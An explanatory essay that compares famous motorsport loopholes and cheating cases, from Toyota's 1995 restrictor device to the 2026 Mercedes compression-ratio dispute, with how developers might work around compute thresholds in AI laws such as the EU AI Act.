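# Loopholes in motorsport technical rules and what they show about compute thresholds in AI regulation

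## What is a loophole in a technical rule, and why compare racing with AI?

A loophole in a technical rule is a gap that lets a design satisfy the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Motor racing has a long record of them. Teams employ large engineering staffs to find speed within a written rulebook, and the sport's regulator has spent decades responding to what they find. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken a similar form. They attach legal duties to a measurable quantity, most often the amount of computation used to make an AI system, and the companies that owe those duties also decide how to build the system.

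One case from each field shows the similarity. In 2009 the rules of Formula 1, the top class of single-seater circuit racing, restricted the shape of the diffuser, the upswept rear part of a car's floor that helps to suck the car onto the road. The Brawn team noticed that the wording allowed a second air channel, and its "double diffuser" regained grip that the restrictions were meant to remove. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company behind the model then has extra duties.

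Both rules have a purpose that is hard to measure directly. The racing rule is meant to keep cornering speeds down, and the AI rule is meant to find the models that could do serious harm. The rule-makers therefore used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they cared about. But racing teams earn their living from grip and AI companies from capable models, so they want these whatever the diffuser's dimensions or the operation count.

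Gaps between a rule's proxy and its purpose are of two main kinds. A wording gap lies in how the rule defines a part, an action or a category, and teams used one to justify the double diffuser. A test gap is a difference between the official test and the conditions of real use. F1 Chronicle's *Why Loopholes Keep Beating The F1 Rulebook* attributes test gaps to inspectors' need to check every car quickly and in the same way, which makes the test predictable and lets engineers work backward from it.

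### Loopholes, cheating and efficiency

A loophole is a design that would still be legal if the inspectors knew everything about it, but whose result does not serve the purpose of the rule. People often use the word for two other things. One is plain cheating, in which a design passes inspection only because something about it is hidden. The other is efficient compliance, the ordinary cleverness that a rule leaves room for, which is legal and serves the rule's purpose.

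The Toyota affair of 1995 is about as clear a case of cheating as motorsport offers. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the sport's governing body, wanted to limit the leading cars in that year's World Rally Championship to 300 horsepower for safety, according to the classic-car dealer Girardo & Co. To do this, the FIA used a restrictor, a narrow ring through which all the turbocharger's air had to pass. An engine can burn only as much fuel as its air supply allows, so a smaller ring means less power.

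RallySport Magazine has preserved an explanation by Max Mosley, then the FIA's president, of how Toyota Team Europe got round the restrictor rule. A hose held by three screw clips ran from the turbocharger to the air filter and completely covered the restrictor. One of the clips needed a special tool because tightening it also pulled the restrictor outwards, opening a 5 mm gap on the engine side of the ring. Extra air entered through the gap without passing through the restriction. The last clip locked the ring in its new position with claws. An inspector had to undo the clips to examine the part, but undoing the middle one released the claws and let a flange acting as a spring push the restrictor back to its legal position before the inspector could see it. The motorsport venue Goodwood puts the gain at 25 per cent more airflow and roughly 50 extra horsepower.

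The cars' speed first raised suspicion. At Rally Australia, the Toyotas ran side by side with Subarus on a televised asphalt stage and visibly pulled away from the start. Nicky Grist, who was co-driving one of the Toyotas, later suggested to RallySport Magazine that the team might never have been caught if it had waited until after that stage to fit the device. Inspectors found the device at the Catalunya rally in Spain. The restrictor could move without disturbing its seals, air could reach the engine without passing through the restrictor, and the restrictor could sit more than the permitted 50 mm from the turbine.

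On 3 November 1995 the FIA's World Motor Sport Council excluded Toyota's team from that year's championship and suspended it for twelve months. Mosley called the system "the most sophisticated and ingenious device" of his 30 years in the sport. The Independent's *Toyota team pick up a one-year ban* reported the next day that Toyota did not contest the illegality. Its representatives said only that the decision had come from "a certain level of the team" and that management had not known. According to *Benetton defense fails in rally world* (1995), a similar plea had worked for the Benetton Formula 1 team a year earlier, when the FIA accepted that a junior employee had altered the team's refuelling equipment, but it did not work for Toyota. Motor Sport's *1995 RAC Rally report* found that most people at the next rally, including rival teams, thought the suspension too harsh, though nobody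 defended the cheating.

Toyota's device fails the first question at once. It worked only while inspectors did not know about it, and when they did know, the team had no argument left to make. The double diffuser had the opposite history. Its rivals learned of it, challenged it and took the dispute to the FIA's highest court, which had the design in front of it and ruled it legal. What the double diffuser fails is the second question. (A team can also show its design openly and lose the argument. It has then broken the rule without cheating.)

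Efficient compliance is harder to identify, because the same engineering can be efficient compliance or a loophole depending on the rule's purpose. Formula 1 limits the rate at which fuel energy may flow to the engine, which encourages manufacturers to get more power from the same energy. Under the 1995 rally rule, better combustion would have been just as open and legal but less welcome, because the FIA was restricting airflow to hold down power.

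The same questions sort AI cases in much the same way. A company that under-reports its operation count is cheating. One that builds a modest model, stays below the threshold and has fewer duties is doing what the law intends, since thresholds exist partly to spare small developers. A company has found a loophole if it matches the capability of a regulated model while keeping the count low, say by doing the computation after training instead of during it. Steady improvement in training methods is harder to classify, because it lets everyone do more with the same number of operations and so makes the count a less reliable proxy, whether or not anyone intends that.

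The second question also has a weakness, because somebody has to say what the purpose was. The FIA's *General Regulatory Provisions* (2026) list objectives for the Formula 1 rules as a whole, and officials must interpret the rules in ways that further them. But those objectives include both competitive balance and the preservation of "innovation", and a clever reading of the diffuser rule works against the first while serving the second.

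### Who makes and enforces the rules of Formula 1

The FIA is a private association with no state powers. Its rules bind the teams because a team must accept them to enter the championship. The legal publication Secjure likens the FIA's role to that of a legislature combined with a regulator. The comparison is fair, although separate bodies within the FIA write the rules and judge cases.

The technical regulations specify what a car may be. Many are numerical limits. For example, the FIA's *Technical Regulations* (2026) limit the distance between the front and rear axles to 3,400 mm. The World Motor Sport Council, the body that sentenced Toyota, must approve any amendments, which normally go through advisory committees and the Formula 1 Commission first. Safety changes can skip those earlier stages.

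A car must comply "at all times" during a race weekend, and the team has to prove it. Except for safety features and electronics, the proof must come from physical inspection of the hardware. Under the FIA's *Sporting Regulations* (2026), the FIA's Technical Delegate is responsible for this inspection, called scrutineering, and may order any check on any car until the event ends. After qualifying, which sets the starting order, the FIA also selects particular cars for further examination. The duty to comply at all times matters for test gaps because passing the official test is strong evidence that a part is legal, but the part must also comply when it is not being tested.

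When a rule is unclear, a team may write to the FIA to describe its design, with drawings, explain how it will make the car faster, and ask whether it is allowed. The FIA may circulate its answer to every team. It also issues technical directives, notices in which it explains to teams how it interprets a rule or will check compliance. The public rarely sees them. Somerfield notes in *What is a Technical Directive in F1?* that the FIA can produce one between races, and that dozens may apply at the same time. Directives are formally only advice; they are not part of the regulations and cannot add to them. Teams heed them because they show what the FIA will argue if the matter reaches the stewards.

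The stewards are officials who rule on alleged breaches at an event. The FIA nominates three or four, and the national motorsport authority adds one. A team can usually appeal their decision to the International Court of Appeal, which makes the final decision on what the regulations mean and so can reject the interpretation of the department that wrote a directive. The World Motor Sport Council heard the Toyota case in 1995, but serious disciplinary matters outside the stewards' remit now go to a separate International Tribunal.

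Liability is strict, and the current provisions leave little room for the plea that Toyota tried. The FIA does not have to prove that a team broke a rule on purpose, or even carelessly, and a team is responsible for whatever its staff do on its behalf. When the penalty is set, "wilful concealment" is a reason to make it heavier. A team that honestly misreads a rule and one that hides a device can therefore commit the same breach but receive very different punishments.

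### Training, parameters, FLOP and benchmarks

The quantities in AI law need more explanation than the length of a car. An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model, the type behind today's chatbots, has billions of parameters or more. Training sets their values. The developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across an enormous body of text. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. They then fine-tune the model in shorter rounds to adapt it to particular tasks or teach it to follow instructions.

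A single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of operations counted toward making it. This total is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measure how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make operations per second the car's speed. The EU's figure of 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip performing a million billion operations every second would need more than 300 years to reach it, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

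A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method, used to compare what models can do. One long-standing example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

Regulators count operations, even though they worry about what a model can do, mainly because of an empirical regularity that researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase training compute, together with parameters and data, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities also grow, though less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers will show a leap even when the underlying skill rose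 gradually. The article replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is whether it crashes. On either view, more compute tends to mean a more capable model, but a regulator can't tell from the operation count which dangerous abilities will appear or when.

Compute also has practical advantages for regulators. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas testing a model on a benchmark requires the model to be at least partly trained. An outsider can in principle verify the compute used afterwards. Because 10^25 operations cost millions of dollars, a threshold at that level does not affect most universities and small firms.

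Compute is still a loose proxy. According to an estimate cited in the article, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a fixed number of operations yields more capability each year. A compute threshold can also miss hazardous specialised models, which can need very little compute to train. When researchers used a drug-discovery model called MegaSyn to search for toxic molecules, it generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and pairing it with a way to update the number.

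### Limits and thresholds

A racing limit forbids anything beyond it, so a Formula 1 car with a wheelbase of 3,401 mm is illegal. Most AI thresholds instead mark the point above which legal duties begin. A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may keep training it and selling it in Europe, but it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure.

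A racing team can get past a technical limit only through a loophole or by cheating, so every team designs up to the limit and looks for a way around it. By contrast, an AI company can openly cross a compute threshold and pay the cost of compliance. Its incentive to engineer around the threshold therefore depends on whether complying would cost more than keeping its compute count down. That incentive is probably weak for a company planning a model far above the threshold, and should be strongest for one whose model would land just over it.

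A badly set limit also has different effects in racing and AI. A racing limit that is too strict bans harmless cars. A compute threshold that is too low subjects harmless models to evaluation and reporting. This is a real burden but a smaller one than a ban, so a regulator can tolerate a rougher proxy. The opposite risk is that a capable model stays under the threshold and escapes the closer examination that would have shown what it could do.

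Some proposals go further than imposing duties. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal, would have required developers of high-compute models to obtain a permit before training them. Other writers have suggested a compute ceiling above which nobody could develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as an international safety consortium. A company that reached such a ceiling would be in the same position as a Formula 1 team today, unable to exceed the limit lawfully by spending more.

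## How have racing teams exploited the wording of a rule?

A wording gap usually comes down to one phrase in a rule, sometimes only a word or two.

### The stated purpose of a part

Formula 1's rule-makers banned movable aerodynamic devices at the end of the 1960s, after several tall wings had broken at speed. According to Straw's *Nine things you may not know about Brabham's iconic F1 fan car*, they added an exception for 1978 that let teams use a moving device if its primary purpose was not aerodynamic.

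Gordon Murray, the Brabham team's designer, needed more downforce, the aerodynamic load that presses a car onto the road. Lotus got it from tunnels shaped into the underside of its cars, but Brabham's Alfa Romeo engine was too wide to leave room for them. Murray instead laid the BT46B's radiator flat on top of a sealed engine bay. Skirts closed off the space under the car, and a large fan at the back, powered through the gearbox, sucked air out. Some of that air came down through the radiator and cooled the engine. The rest came from beneath the car, lowering the pressure there and pulling the car onto the track.

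In *Vacuum clean-up* (Cooper, 1998), Murray says the Brabham team wanted suction from the start, knew it was illegal, and went back to the rules. The breakthrough was the phrase "primary function". The team looked in a dictionary and asked lawyers, who said it meant more than 50 per cent, so Brabham only had to show that cooling was more than half of what the fan did.

The Commission Sportive Internationale (CSI), which then ran the sport for the FIA, accepted this from a description alone. Five teams protested at the Swedish Grand Prix in June 1978, but the stewards rejected the protests and Niki Lauda won the race for Brabham. CSI inspectors then examined the fan. Motor Sport's *The Brabham-Alfa Romeo fan* gave Murray's estimate of the cooling share as 70 per cent and reported that the inspectors roughly agreed. Straw puts their measurement above 55 per cent, and Racer (2021) quotes Murray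 recalling 60. All these figures pass the lawyers' test, but they measure the share of the fan's airflow or power used for cooling, which is weak evidence of why Brabham fitted it.

Motor Sport reported that the CSI banned fans from 23 June on safety grounds but let the Swedish result stand. Murray told Auto123 that the CSI never banned the car, and that other constructors pressed him and Brabham's owner, Bernie Ecclestone, to withdraw it. On either account, nobody ruled the car illegal. Straw dates the change in the rule's wording to 1979.

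To keep anyone from measuring the fan's benefit, Brabham had its drivers qualify on full fuel tanks. They still started second and third, about seven-tenths of a second slower than the leading Lotus, and Lauda then won by more than half a minute. Ecclestone told Cooper that the cars could have gone about ten seconds a lap faster, which sounds more like a boast than an estimate. Murray recalled that the fan could produce slightly more downforce than the car weighed when the car was standing still.

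Renault tried much the same argument in 2006 and lost. By then Article 3.15 of the technical regulations required any specific part of the car "influencing its aerodynamic performance" to stay immobile relative to the sprung part of the car, which is the part that rides on the suspension springs. The aim had not changed, but the article made no exception for parts with another primary purpose.

Renault's device was a tuned mass damper, a weight of 5 to 10 kg held between two springs in a casing attached to the bodywork. When the car ran over a bump, the weight moved against the bounce and steadied the nose. This also kept the front wing at a more even height above the road, which helps the wing work. Renault's expert witness called the aerodynamic benefit "small, secondary, and incidental" to controlling vibration. According to Autosport, Renault also argued at the stewards' hearing that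 an ordinary hydraulic damper has moving parts inside it and affects the car's aerodynamics too, so it was inconsistent to allow one and forbid the other.

The stewards at the German Grand Prix accepted the damper on 28 July. The FIA appealed, and its International Court of Appeal ruled for the FIA on 22 August. The judgment, the FIA's *Appeal against Decision N°8 handed down by the Stewards of the Meeting* (2006), held that Article 3.15 applied "whatever the benefit may be", so the FIA needed only the small aerodynamic effect that Renault had admitted. The court also held that the damper was not suspension, which the rules defined as the means of suspending the wheels from the body. It did not discuss the comparison with ordinary dampers.

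There is little evidence of how much the damper helped. Renault had used it since September 2005, according to Autosport (2006), and left it off in Germany while the dispute continued. RaceFans records that Renault's cars finished that race fifth and sixth, while Ferrari took the first two places, but a single race can't distinguish the damper's effect from those of tyres, weather and the track.

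### The definition of a part: the Lotus 88

By 1981 the rules required teams to fix any part with an aerodynamic effect rigidly to the "entirely sprung part" of the car. This stopped designers from mounting wings directly on the uprights, the pieces that hold the wheels.

Lotus had a good engineering reason to want what the rule prevented. Its cars produced so much downforce that they needed very stiff springs, which gave the driver a rough ride, and an earlier model had bounced so violently that its front wheels left the road. The Lotus 88 had two structures, one inside the other. The inner structure carried the driver, fuel and engine on a suspension soft enough to absorb bumps. The outer one carried the bodywork and sat on its own small springs, which were attached to the uprights. At speed, the air pushed the outer structure down until those springs were fully compressed, and the downforce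 then went straight into the wheels.

Peter Wright, one of the car's designers, recalls in *Lotus T88* (2001) that an aerodynamic part had to belong to something sprung, so Lotus gave the body its own suspension, and no rule limited how stiff a suspension could be. The team deliberately called the car "twin-chassis" rather than "twin-body". According to Jenkinson, in *Ingenuity quashed*, nobody had defined the "entirely sprung part" or the "vehicle", and people could not even agree whether "chassis" in the rules was singular or plural.

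Inspectors passed the Lotus 88 at Long Beach, the first race of the season. Ten of the 15 teams protested, according to F1Technical's *Lotus 88 Cosworth*, and officials stopped the car during practice. The American motorsport authority sided with Lotus on appeal, but officials stopped the car again in Brazil and Argentina. An FIA tribunal then found it illegal, relying on a general definition of the chassis as the structure that holds the mechanical components and the bodywork together. Jenkinson objected that this definition did not prevent a car from having two chassis.

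Colin Chapman, the founder of Lotus, tried again with a revised car, the 88B, which he described as having no "chassis", only an inner and an outer "sprung structure". Motor Sport's *The Lotus 88B* reported that the technical commission of Britain's Royal Automobile Club took legal advice on the wording and unanimously found that the car broke no current rule. Chapman answered the complaint that the outer springs would compress fully at speed by saying that the same thing happened on a Williams or a Brabham. The sport's international authorities rejected the 88B too, and no version of the car started a Grand Prix.

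Wright maintains that every independent judge found the car legal and that rivals and sporting politics kept it from racing. Wright is not a neutral source, but the British opinion gives the claim some support. There is almost no evidence of how fast the car was. In a damp test it lapped about a second quicker than an Alfa Romeo, if Wright remembers correctly, but Wright admits never finding out whether the idea worked. The outer structure also exploited a gap in the test, because it stood the required 6 cm off the ground in the pits but sank on the track.

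### The definition of a surface: the double diffuser

The double diffuser of 2009 also depended on definitions, and this time the court accepted the team's reading. The FIA had rewritten the bodywork rules for that season to make overtaking easier. A car that follows another closely loses grip in the wake, the disturbed air behind the car in front, and an advisory group had proposed ways to reduce this problem. Rival teams told the court that the group wanted to cut downforce by up to half from its 2006 level. Among other changes, the FIA moved the diffuser back by 330 mm and limited its height.

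F1Technical's *Full diffuser decision of the FIA Court of Appeal* (2009) reproduces the rules and the court's reasons. Seen from below, the floor of a car had to lie on two flat levels: a lower one, the reference plane, and a higher one, the step plane. Vertical walls, which the rules called transitions, joined the edge of the lower surface to the higher one. Four provisions mattered:

- A car needed no wall at any point where no step-plane surface was visible directly above the edge of the reference plane.
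- The parts on the two planes, and the transition between them, had to be solid, continuous and impervious.
- The surfaces on the two planes could have "fully enclosed holes", as long as no part of the car was visible through them from directly below.
- Just behind the rear axle, bodywork could be no more than 175 mm above the reference plane if it was "visible from beneath the car".

Brawn, Toyota and Williams cut away the edges of the two planes so that they no longer overlapped in some places. The cars needed no wall in those places because there was no step plane above the edge. This left each car with several separate walls, and air rose through the gaps between them into a second diffuser above the ordinary one. The teams argued that the height limit did not apply to the upper diffuser because the lower one hid it from below.

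The stewards in Australia examined the cars and rejected protests from Ferrari, Renault and Red Bull. The three teams appealed, and McLaren and BMW supported them. The FIA defended the stewards' decisions, and the International Court of Appeal heard the case on 14 April 2009.

Much of the case concerned whether the planes and walls formed one surface or several. The FIA accepted that if they formed one, the gaps were breaks in it and the cars were illegal. It argued that they were separate surfaces with spaces between them, because an author who wanted one continuous surface would have used an expression such as "the surface thus formed". The court agreed. Each plane and each wall had to be continuous and impervious, but nothing required them to be so together. The court acknowledged the odd consequence that one wall with a hole in it would be illegal while two walls with a space between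 them were legal, but called this "the necessary result" of the regulations as written. For the same reason, the spaces were not "holes", and the conditions for holes did not apply.

The rivals pointed out that the rules used "transition" in the singular. The court replied that a neighbouring article used the plural, and that a car restricted to one wall could not have one on each side. The rivals had also used several walls themselves, as Ferrari admitted at the hearing. Ferrari said that its earlier cars had been in breach too, but only slightly, and that the FIA had tolerated it. The rivals also objected that the exception to the wall requirement was meant only for the front of the car, where the reference plane extends with no step plane above it. The court found no words that limited it to the front.

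The court did reject one of Brawn's arguments, that surfaces on different planes could count as "continuous" if a line could be drawn from one to the next. It reasoned that this would make every part of a car and everything touching it continuous, so the word would not restrict anything.

The rivals' broadest argument relied on the purpose stated in the bodywork article's opening sentence, which listed minimising the harm a car's wake does to a following car as one of the article's aims. The court was willing to use that sentence to interpret ambiguous text but not to override clear text, and it found most of the relevant text clear. It also had no conclusive evidence that the new diffusers worsened the wake, and had heard some evidence that they did not. The FIA produced minutes from 2008 in which its technical head, Charlie Whiting, described the sentence as a safeguard that would let the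 FIA change the rules if downforce returned to 2006 levels. He had not intended it as a means of penalising anyone.

The same article contained a narrow clause against circumvention, which barred teams from assuming "infinite precision" in certain dimensions to get round a rule's intention. Red Bull accused Brawn of doing this but offered no proof, and the FIA's engineers had found no sign of it.

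Renault and Red Bull also said the FIA had earlier told them that similar designs were illegal. The FIA denied that the questions had been the same. The court held that even an inconsistent opinion would not have mattered, because such opinions are only advice. The three teams had also not been required to ask for one. The court dismissed all nine appeals.

The diffuser's benefit showed in the results but is hard to measure. RNZ's *F1 international court of appeal to decide on legality of diffusers* (2009) noted that Brawn had been comfortably quickest in both races held by then, and that Brawn and Toyota held the top two places in the standings. Williams had the same kind of diffuser but was not at the top with them, so the diffuser can't fully explain their lead. Mario Theissen, who ran BMW's team, said in F1Technical's *We will accept the decision* (2009) that the ruling meant the intended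 cut in downforce and cornering speed had not been achieved, and that seven teams would now have to spend heavily on modifying their cars.

### The definition of an action

In 2010 McLaren found a way to change a car's aerodynamics without moving any part of the car. The rule used against Renault still required aerodynamic parts to stay immobile. McLaren's system, known as the F-duct, took in air ahead of the cockpit and fed it through a duct with an opening beside the driver. On a straight, the driver covered the opening with a leg. This sent the air to a slot in the rear wing, where it disrupted the flow over the wing and reduced drag. McLaren argued that only the driver had moved, and that a driver is not part of the car. FIA officials accepted the system before the first race. Most estimates of the gain in top speed were around 10 km/h.

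Mercedes used a similar distinction in 2020. The rules banned adjusting the suspension while the car was moving, which helped keep out the computer-controlled suspensions of the early 1990s. Mercedes built a steering wheel that the driver could also pull and push. Pulling it on a straight changed the angle of the front wheels relative to each other, and pushing it back restored the angle for the next corner. Red Bull protested in Austria that this adjusted the suspension. Mercedes answered that turning the front wheels with the steering wheel is steering, and the stewards agreed that the system was part of the steering, though an unconventional one. The main benefit was control over the temperature of the front tyres, but outsiders could only guess how much lap time it saved.

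### The definition of a category

The Le Mans 24 Hours has long had classes for racing versions of road cars. In 1994 its organisers wanted these cars to compete with prototypes, which are built purely for racing, so they gave the road-based cars some advantages, including a larger fuel tank. Each of these cars had to have a road-legal version, but the rules did not require the manufacturer to build more than one.

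Porsche had a suitable racing car in the 962, a 1980s prototype that the German entrepreneur Jochen Dauer had been converting for the road. Porsche developed a racing version of Dauer's conversion and entered it as a GT car, arguing that a road-legal model existed, and the organisers accepted the entry. The Dauer 962 won the race outright, ahead of a Toyota prototype, and a second one finished third. The bigger tank let the cars run longer between fuel stops, though nobody can say how much that contributed to the result.

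A minimum production number makes this kind of entry more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The FIA's GT championship required 25 road cars, but Mercedes began racing its CLK GTR in 1997 and delivered the road cars to customers afterwards.

### What the successful arguments had in common

The teams that won their disputes could point to words that limited the rule and to a fact that put their car outside that limit. Brabham relied on the word "primary" and a measurement of airflow, while the diffuser teams relied on the phrase "visible from beneath" and a part that could not be seen from there. Officials could check facts like these without deciding what the rule was for.

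Lotus relied mostly on missing definitions, which turned out to be a weaker argument. If a rulebook does not define "sprung part", a tribunal has to supply a meaning, and it may choose one that makes the car illegal. Proving that its damper had a different main purpose did not help Renault, because "influencing" covers any effect, however small.

It also helped a team if the opposing interpretation would have made cars that everyone already accepted illegal. This counted against Ferrari in the 2009 diffuser case, although Renault's comparison with ordinary dampers had failed three years earlier. The winners did not have to show that their designs served the purpose of the rule. In the diffuser case, the objectors had to show that the designs harmed overtaking, and they did not have enough evidence.

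## How have racing cars passed inspection and behaved differently on track?

A test gap can exist even when the rule is clear. A car can pass inspection and still exceed the limit on the track, because inspectors measure it standing still, often with a cold engine and no air pressing on its wings.

### The 2026 limit on engine compression

Formula 1 introduced new engines in 2026, and the longest dispute about them concerned the compression ratio, which describes how tightly a cylinder squeezes fuel and air before they burn. The swept volume is the space a piston moves through. The clearance volume is the space left above the piston at the top of its stroke. The ratio is then:

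compression ratio = (swept volume + clearance volume) / clearance volume

A higher ratio gets more work out of the same fuel, which is especially valuable under Formula 1's limit on fuel flow.

The limit on the compression ratio was 18:1 until the end of 2025. According to Autosport's *FIA's engine compromise*, the rule-makers lowered it to 16:1 for 2026 to make the engines easier for newcomers to build and to suit sustainable fuels. Audi, one of those newcomers, and Porsche had jointly asked for the lower limit, according to Motorsport.com's *F1 compression ratio saga*. The October version of the regulations (FIA, 2025) set a maximum of 16.0 and specified a test at ambient temperature, which meant testing the engine cold.

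The physical difference between the two limits is tiny. Each cylinder of a 1.6-litre V6 sweeps about 267 cubic centimetres (cc). The clearance volume equals this swept volume divided by one less than the compression ratio, so it is 267 / 15, or about 17.8 cc, at 16:1 and 267 / 17, or about 15.7 cc, at 18:1. The rules fix the bore, the cylinder's diameter, at 80 mm, which gives a cross-section of about 50.3 square centimetres. Over that area, the 2.1 cc difference would form a layer about 0.42 mm thick. An engine that measured 16:1 when cold would therefore reach 18:1 if its pistons rose that much closer to the cylinder head when hot.

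Metal parts do expand by about that much. An aluminium engine block 168 mm tall, the minimum the rules allow, lengthens by about 0.4 mm between 20°C and 130°C. A 120 mm steel connecting rod, which joins the piston to the crankshaft, lengthens by less than 0.2 mm. Because the block lengthens more than the parts inside it, the piston stops slightly further from the head and the ratio normally falls as an engine warms up. Noble reports in *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* that Mercedes' rivals could not work out how it had made the ratio rise instead.

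### What rivals suspected and what anyone established

Over the winter, rival manufacturers came to believe that the Mercedes engine met the limit when cold but exceeded it when hot. *F1 compression ratio saga* traces the rumour partly to someone who knew the Mercedes project and had moved to another team. Audi, Ferrari and Honda sent the FIA a joint letter.

Journalists have described two possible methods. Autosport suggested that the piston and connecting rod might expand in an unusual way, since manufacturers can now print such parts in many layers. Other reports describe a small extra chamber in the cylinder head, joined to the main one by a very narrow passage. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η FIA βάζει τέλος στα «τρικ» των κινητήρων Mercedes και Red Bull*, the extra chamber adds to the clearance volume when the engine is cold, keeping the measured ratio within the limit. When the engine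 is hot and running, the passage supposedly keeps the chamber from filling, which leaves the gas less room. A chamber of 2.1 cc, less than half a teaspoon, would account for the difference between 16:1 and 18:1.

Nobody outside Mercedes has confirmed either method. AP's *FIA revises engine rules amid Mercedes compression ratio saga* reports the company's position that its engine is fully legal. Coch, in *FIA closes compression ratio loophole with F1 2026 rule change*, observes that Mercedes never explicitly denied the allegation and that nobody conclusively proved it. The evidence for the 18:1 figure is even weaker. Montijo (2026), in *Adiós al dominio de Mercedes en la F1*, presents it as fact, but *F1 compression ratio saga* found no proof of it, and Autosport thought the real increase was far smaller. The Motorsport.com article treats a hot ratio above 16:1 as accepted but gives no measurement.

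Estimates of the benefit differ just as widely. Noble reports that rivals put it as high as 13 horsepower, worth 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap. Mercedes' team principal, Toto Wolff, put it at a couple of horsepower at most. The claims can be compared using a textbook formula for the efficiency of an idealised petrol engine, 1 − 1/r^0.4, where r is the compression ratio. With the fuel flow fixed, power rises in proportion to efficiency, and the combustion part of a 2026 engine produces roughly 540 horsepower.

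| Ratio when hot | Clearance volume | Piston closer to head by | Idealised power gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0:1 | 17.8 cc | 0 mm | 0 hp |
| 16.3:1 | 17.4 cc | 0.07 mm | about 2 hp |
| 16.7:1 | 17.0 cc | 0.16 mm | about 4–5 hp |
| 18.0:1 | 15.7 cc | 0.42 mm | about 12 hp |

The rivals' figure is thus about right if the engine reaches 18:1, and Wolff's if it only slightly exceeds 16:1. The two sides may have disagreed more about what ratio the Mercedes engine reached than about the physics. A real engine would not follow the ideal formula exactly, so the table shows only roughly how large the gains are.

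### The argument over the rule

Mercedes could cite the article on compression, which specified a cold test. Its rivals argued that the duty to comply "at all times" meant the 16:1 limit also applied to a hot engine.

At first the FIA seemed content with the rule. *F1 compression ratio saga* reports that Vincent Pereme, the FIA official responsible for engines, had declared the Mercedes design legal, and Autosport writes that the FIA saw no apparent need for a change after technical experts met on 22 January. But Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's single-seater director, later told Autosport that keeping the ratio at 16:1 had been a core objective since the talks with manufacturers in 2022, and that the text left ways to exceed it. He thereby conceded that the test did not serve the rule's purpose, though this was not a finding that Mercedes had exploited the gap.

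In February the FIA asked the manufacturers to vote on a rule change that would require engines to meet the limit at 130°C as well as cold from 1 August. It had worked with them on a way to measure how the ratio changes between ambient and operating temperature. The change needed votes from four of the five manufacturers, plus the FIA and Formula One Management, the company that runs the sport commercially.

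On 28 February the FIA announced the final agreement, under which it would instead test engines both hot and cold from 1 June, and only hot from 2027. All five manufacturers, including Mercedes, had voted for it, according to Autosport's *F1 engine manufacturers and FIA approve tweaks to compression ratio checks* (2026).

The earlier date suited Mercedes' rivals, while Mercedes benefited from keeping the cold test through 2026. An ordinary engine loses compression as it warms, so a rival that had to pass at 16:1 cold would race at slightly less. With only a hot test, that rival could build an engine that started above 16:1 and fell to the limit as it warmed. Wolff called the double test "a fair game for everyone".

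The date may also have been convenient for Mercedes if it needed to modify its engine. *F1 compression ratio saga* points out that teams had three engines for 24 planned races, so each had to last about eight. Monaco, in early June, was due to be the eighth race, so Mercedes could have made any changes when it introduced its second engine.

The FIA (2026) also banned, from 1 June, any component or arrangement that "is designed or functions to" raise the ratio above 16.0 in operating conditions. The ban covers a part that has this effect even if it was designed for another purpose. Under the same article, each manufacturer writes the test procedure for its own engine, following FIA instructions and subject to FIA approval.

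### Before and after the hot test

Inspectors found that every engine they checked at the opening race in Australia complied with the rules. The compression rule still required only a cold test then, so the result could not show how the engines behaved on the track.

Mercedes had said before the change took effect that it would pass the hot test and that its form would not suffer, but its results became less dominant. Montijo counts a win for Mercedes in every race before Monaco and in six of the 14 since then, up to 11 November. The season had been shortened by June, and the calendar published with Formula 1's *Agreement reached on proposed F1 regulatory changes* lists Monaco as the sixth round, so only five races came before it. If Mercedes' 11 wins had fallen at random among the 19 races, it would have won all of the first five about 4 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to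 explain the whole pattern, but the hot test is only one of several things that changed.

TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) lists some of the other factors, including the circuits, car upgrades, reliability and rivals' progress. The FIA also changed other rules during the season, and the Mercedes driver George Russell says in *IA reveals full 2027 rules, drivers welcome progress* (2026) that changes from the Japanese race onwards had made the cars nicer to drive. Even before June, there was evidence against a simple engine explanation. McLaren used the same Mercedes engine but began the year behind the Mercedes team, which *F1 compression ratio saga* attributes to McLaren's weaker management of electrical energy. Red Bull's combustion engine ranked best on the FIA's own performance index, which the FIA uses to grant engine upgrade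 concessions (Hunt, *Flawed Formula*, 2026). This does not clear Mercedes, especially as some reports say Red Bull had a similar compression device.

By mid-November Mercedes had won the championship with driver Kimi Antonelli, and according to TheJudge13 there was no known official finding that the team had broken the compression rule. The lack of such a finding does not show that the ratio stayed at 16:1 when the engine was hot.

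It is uncertain how well the June test worked. F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), relying on the Italian press, reported that inspectors heated the engine's oil to 130°C but had to wait for the cylinder head to cool because they had no instruments for taking the measurement without risking burns. It also said that the FIA allowed ratios up to 16.7:1, and concluded that it was no surprise that the checks found nothing abnormal.

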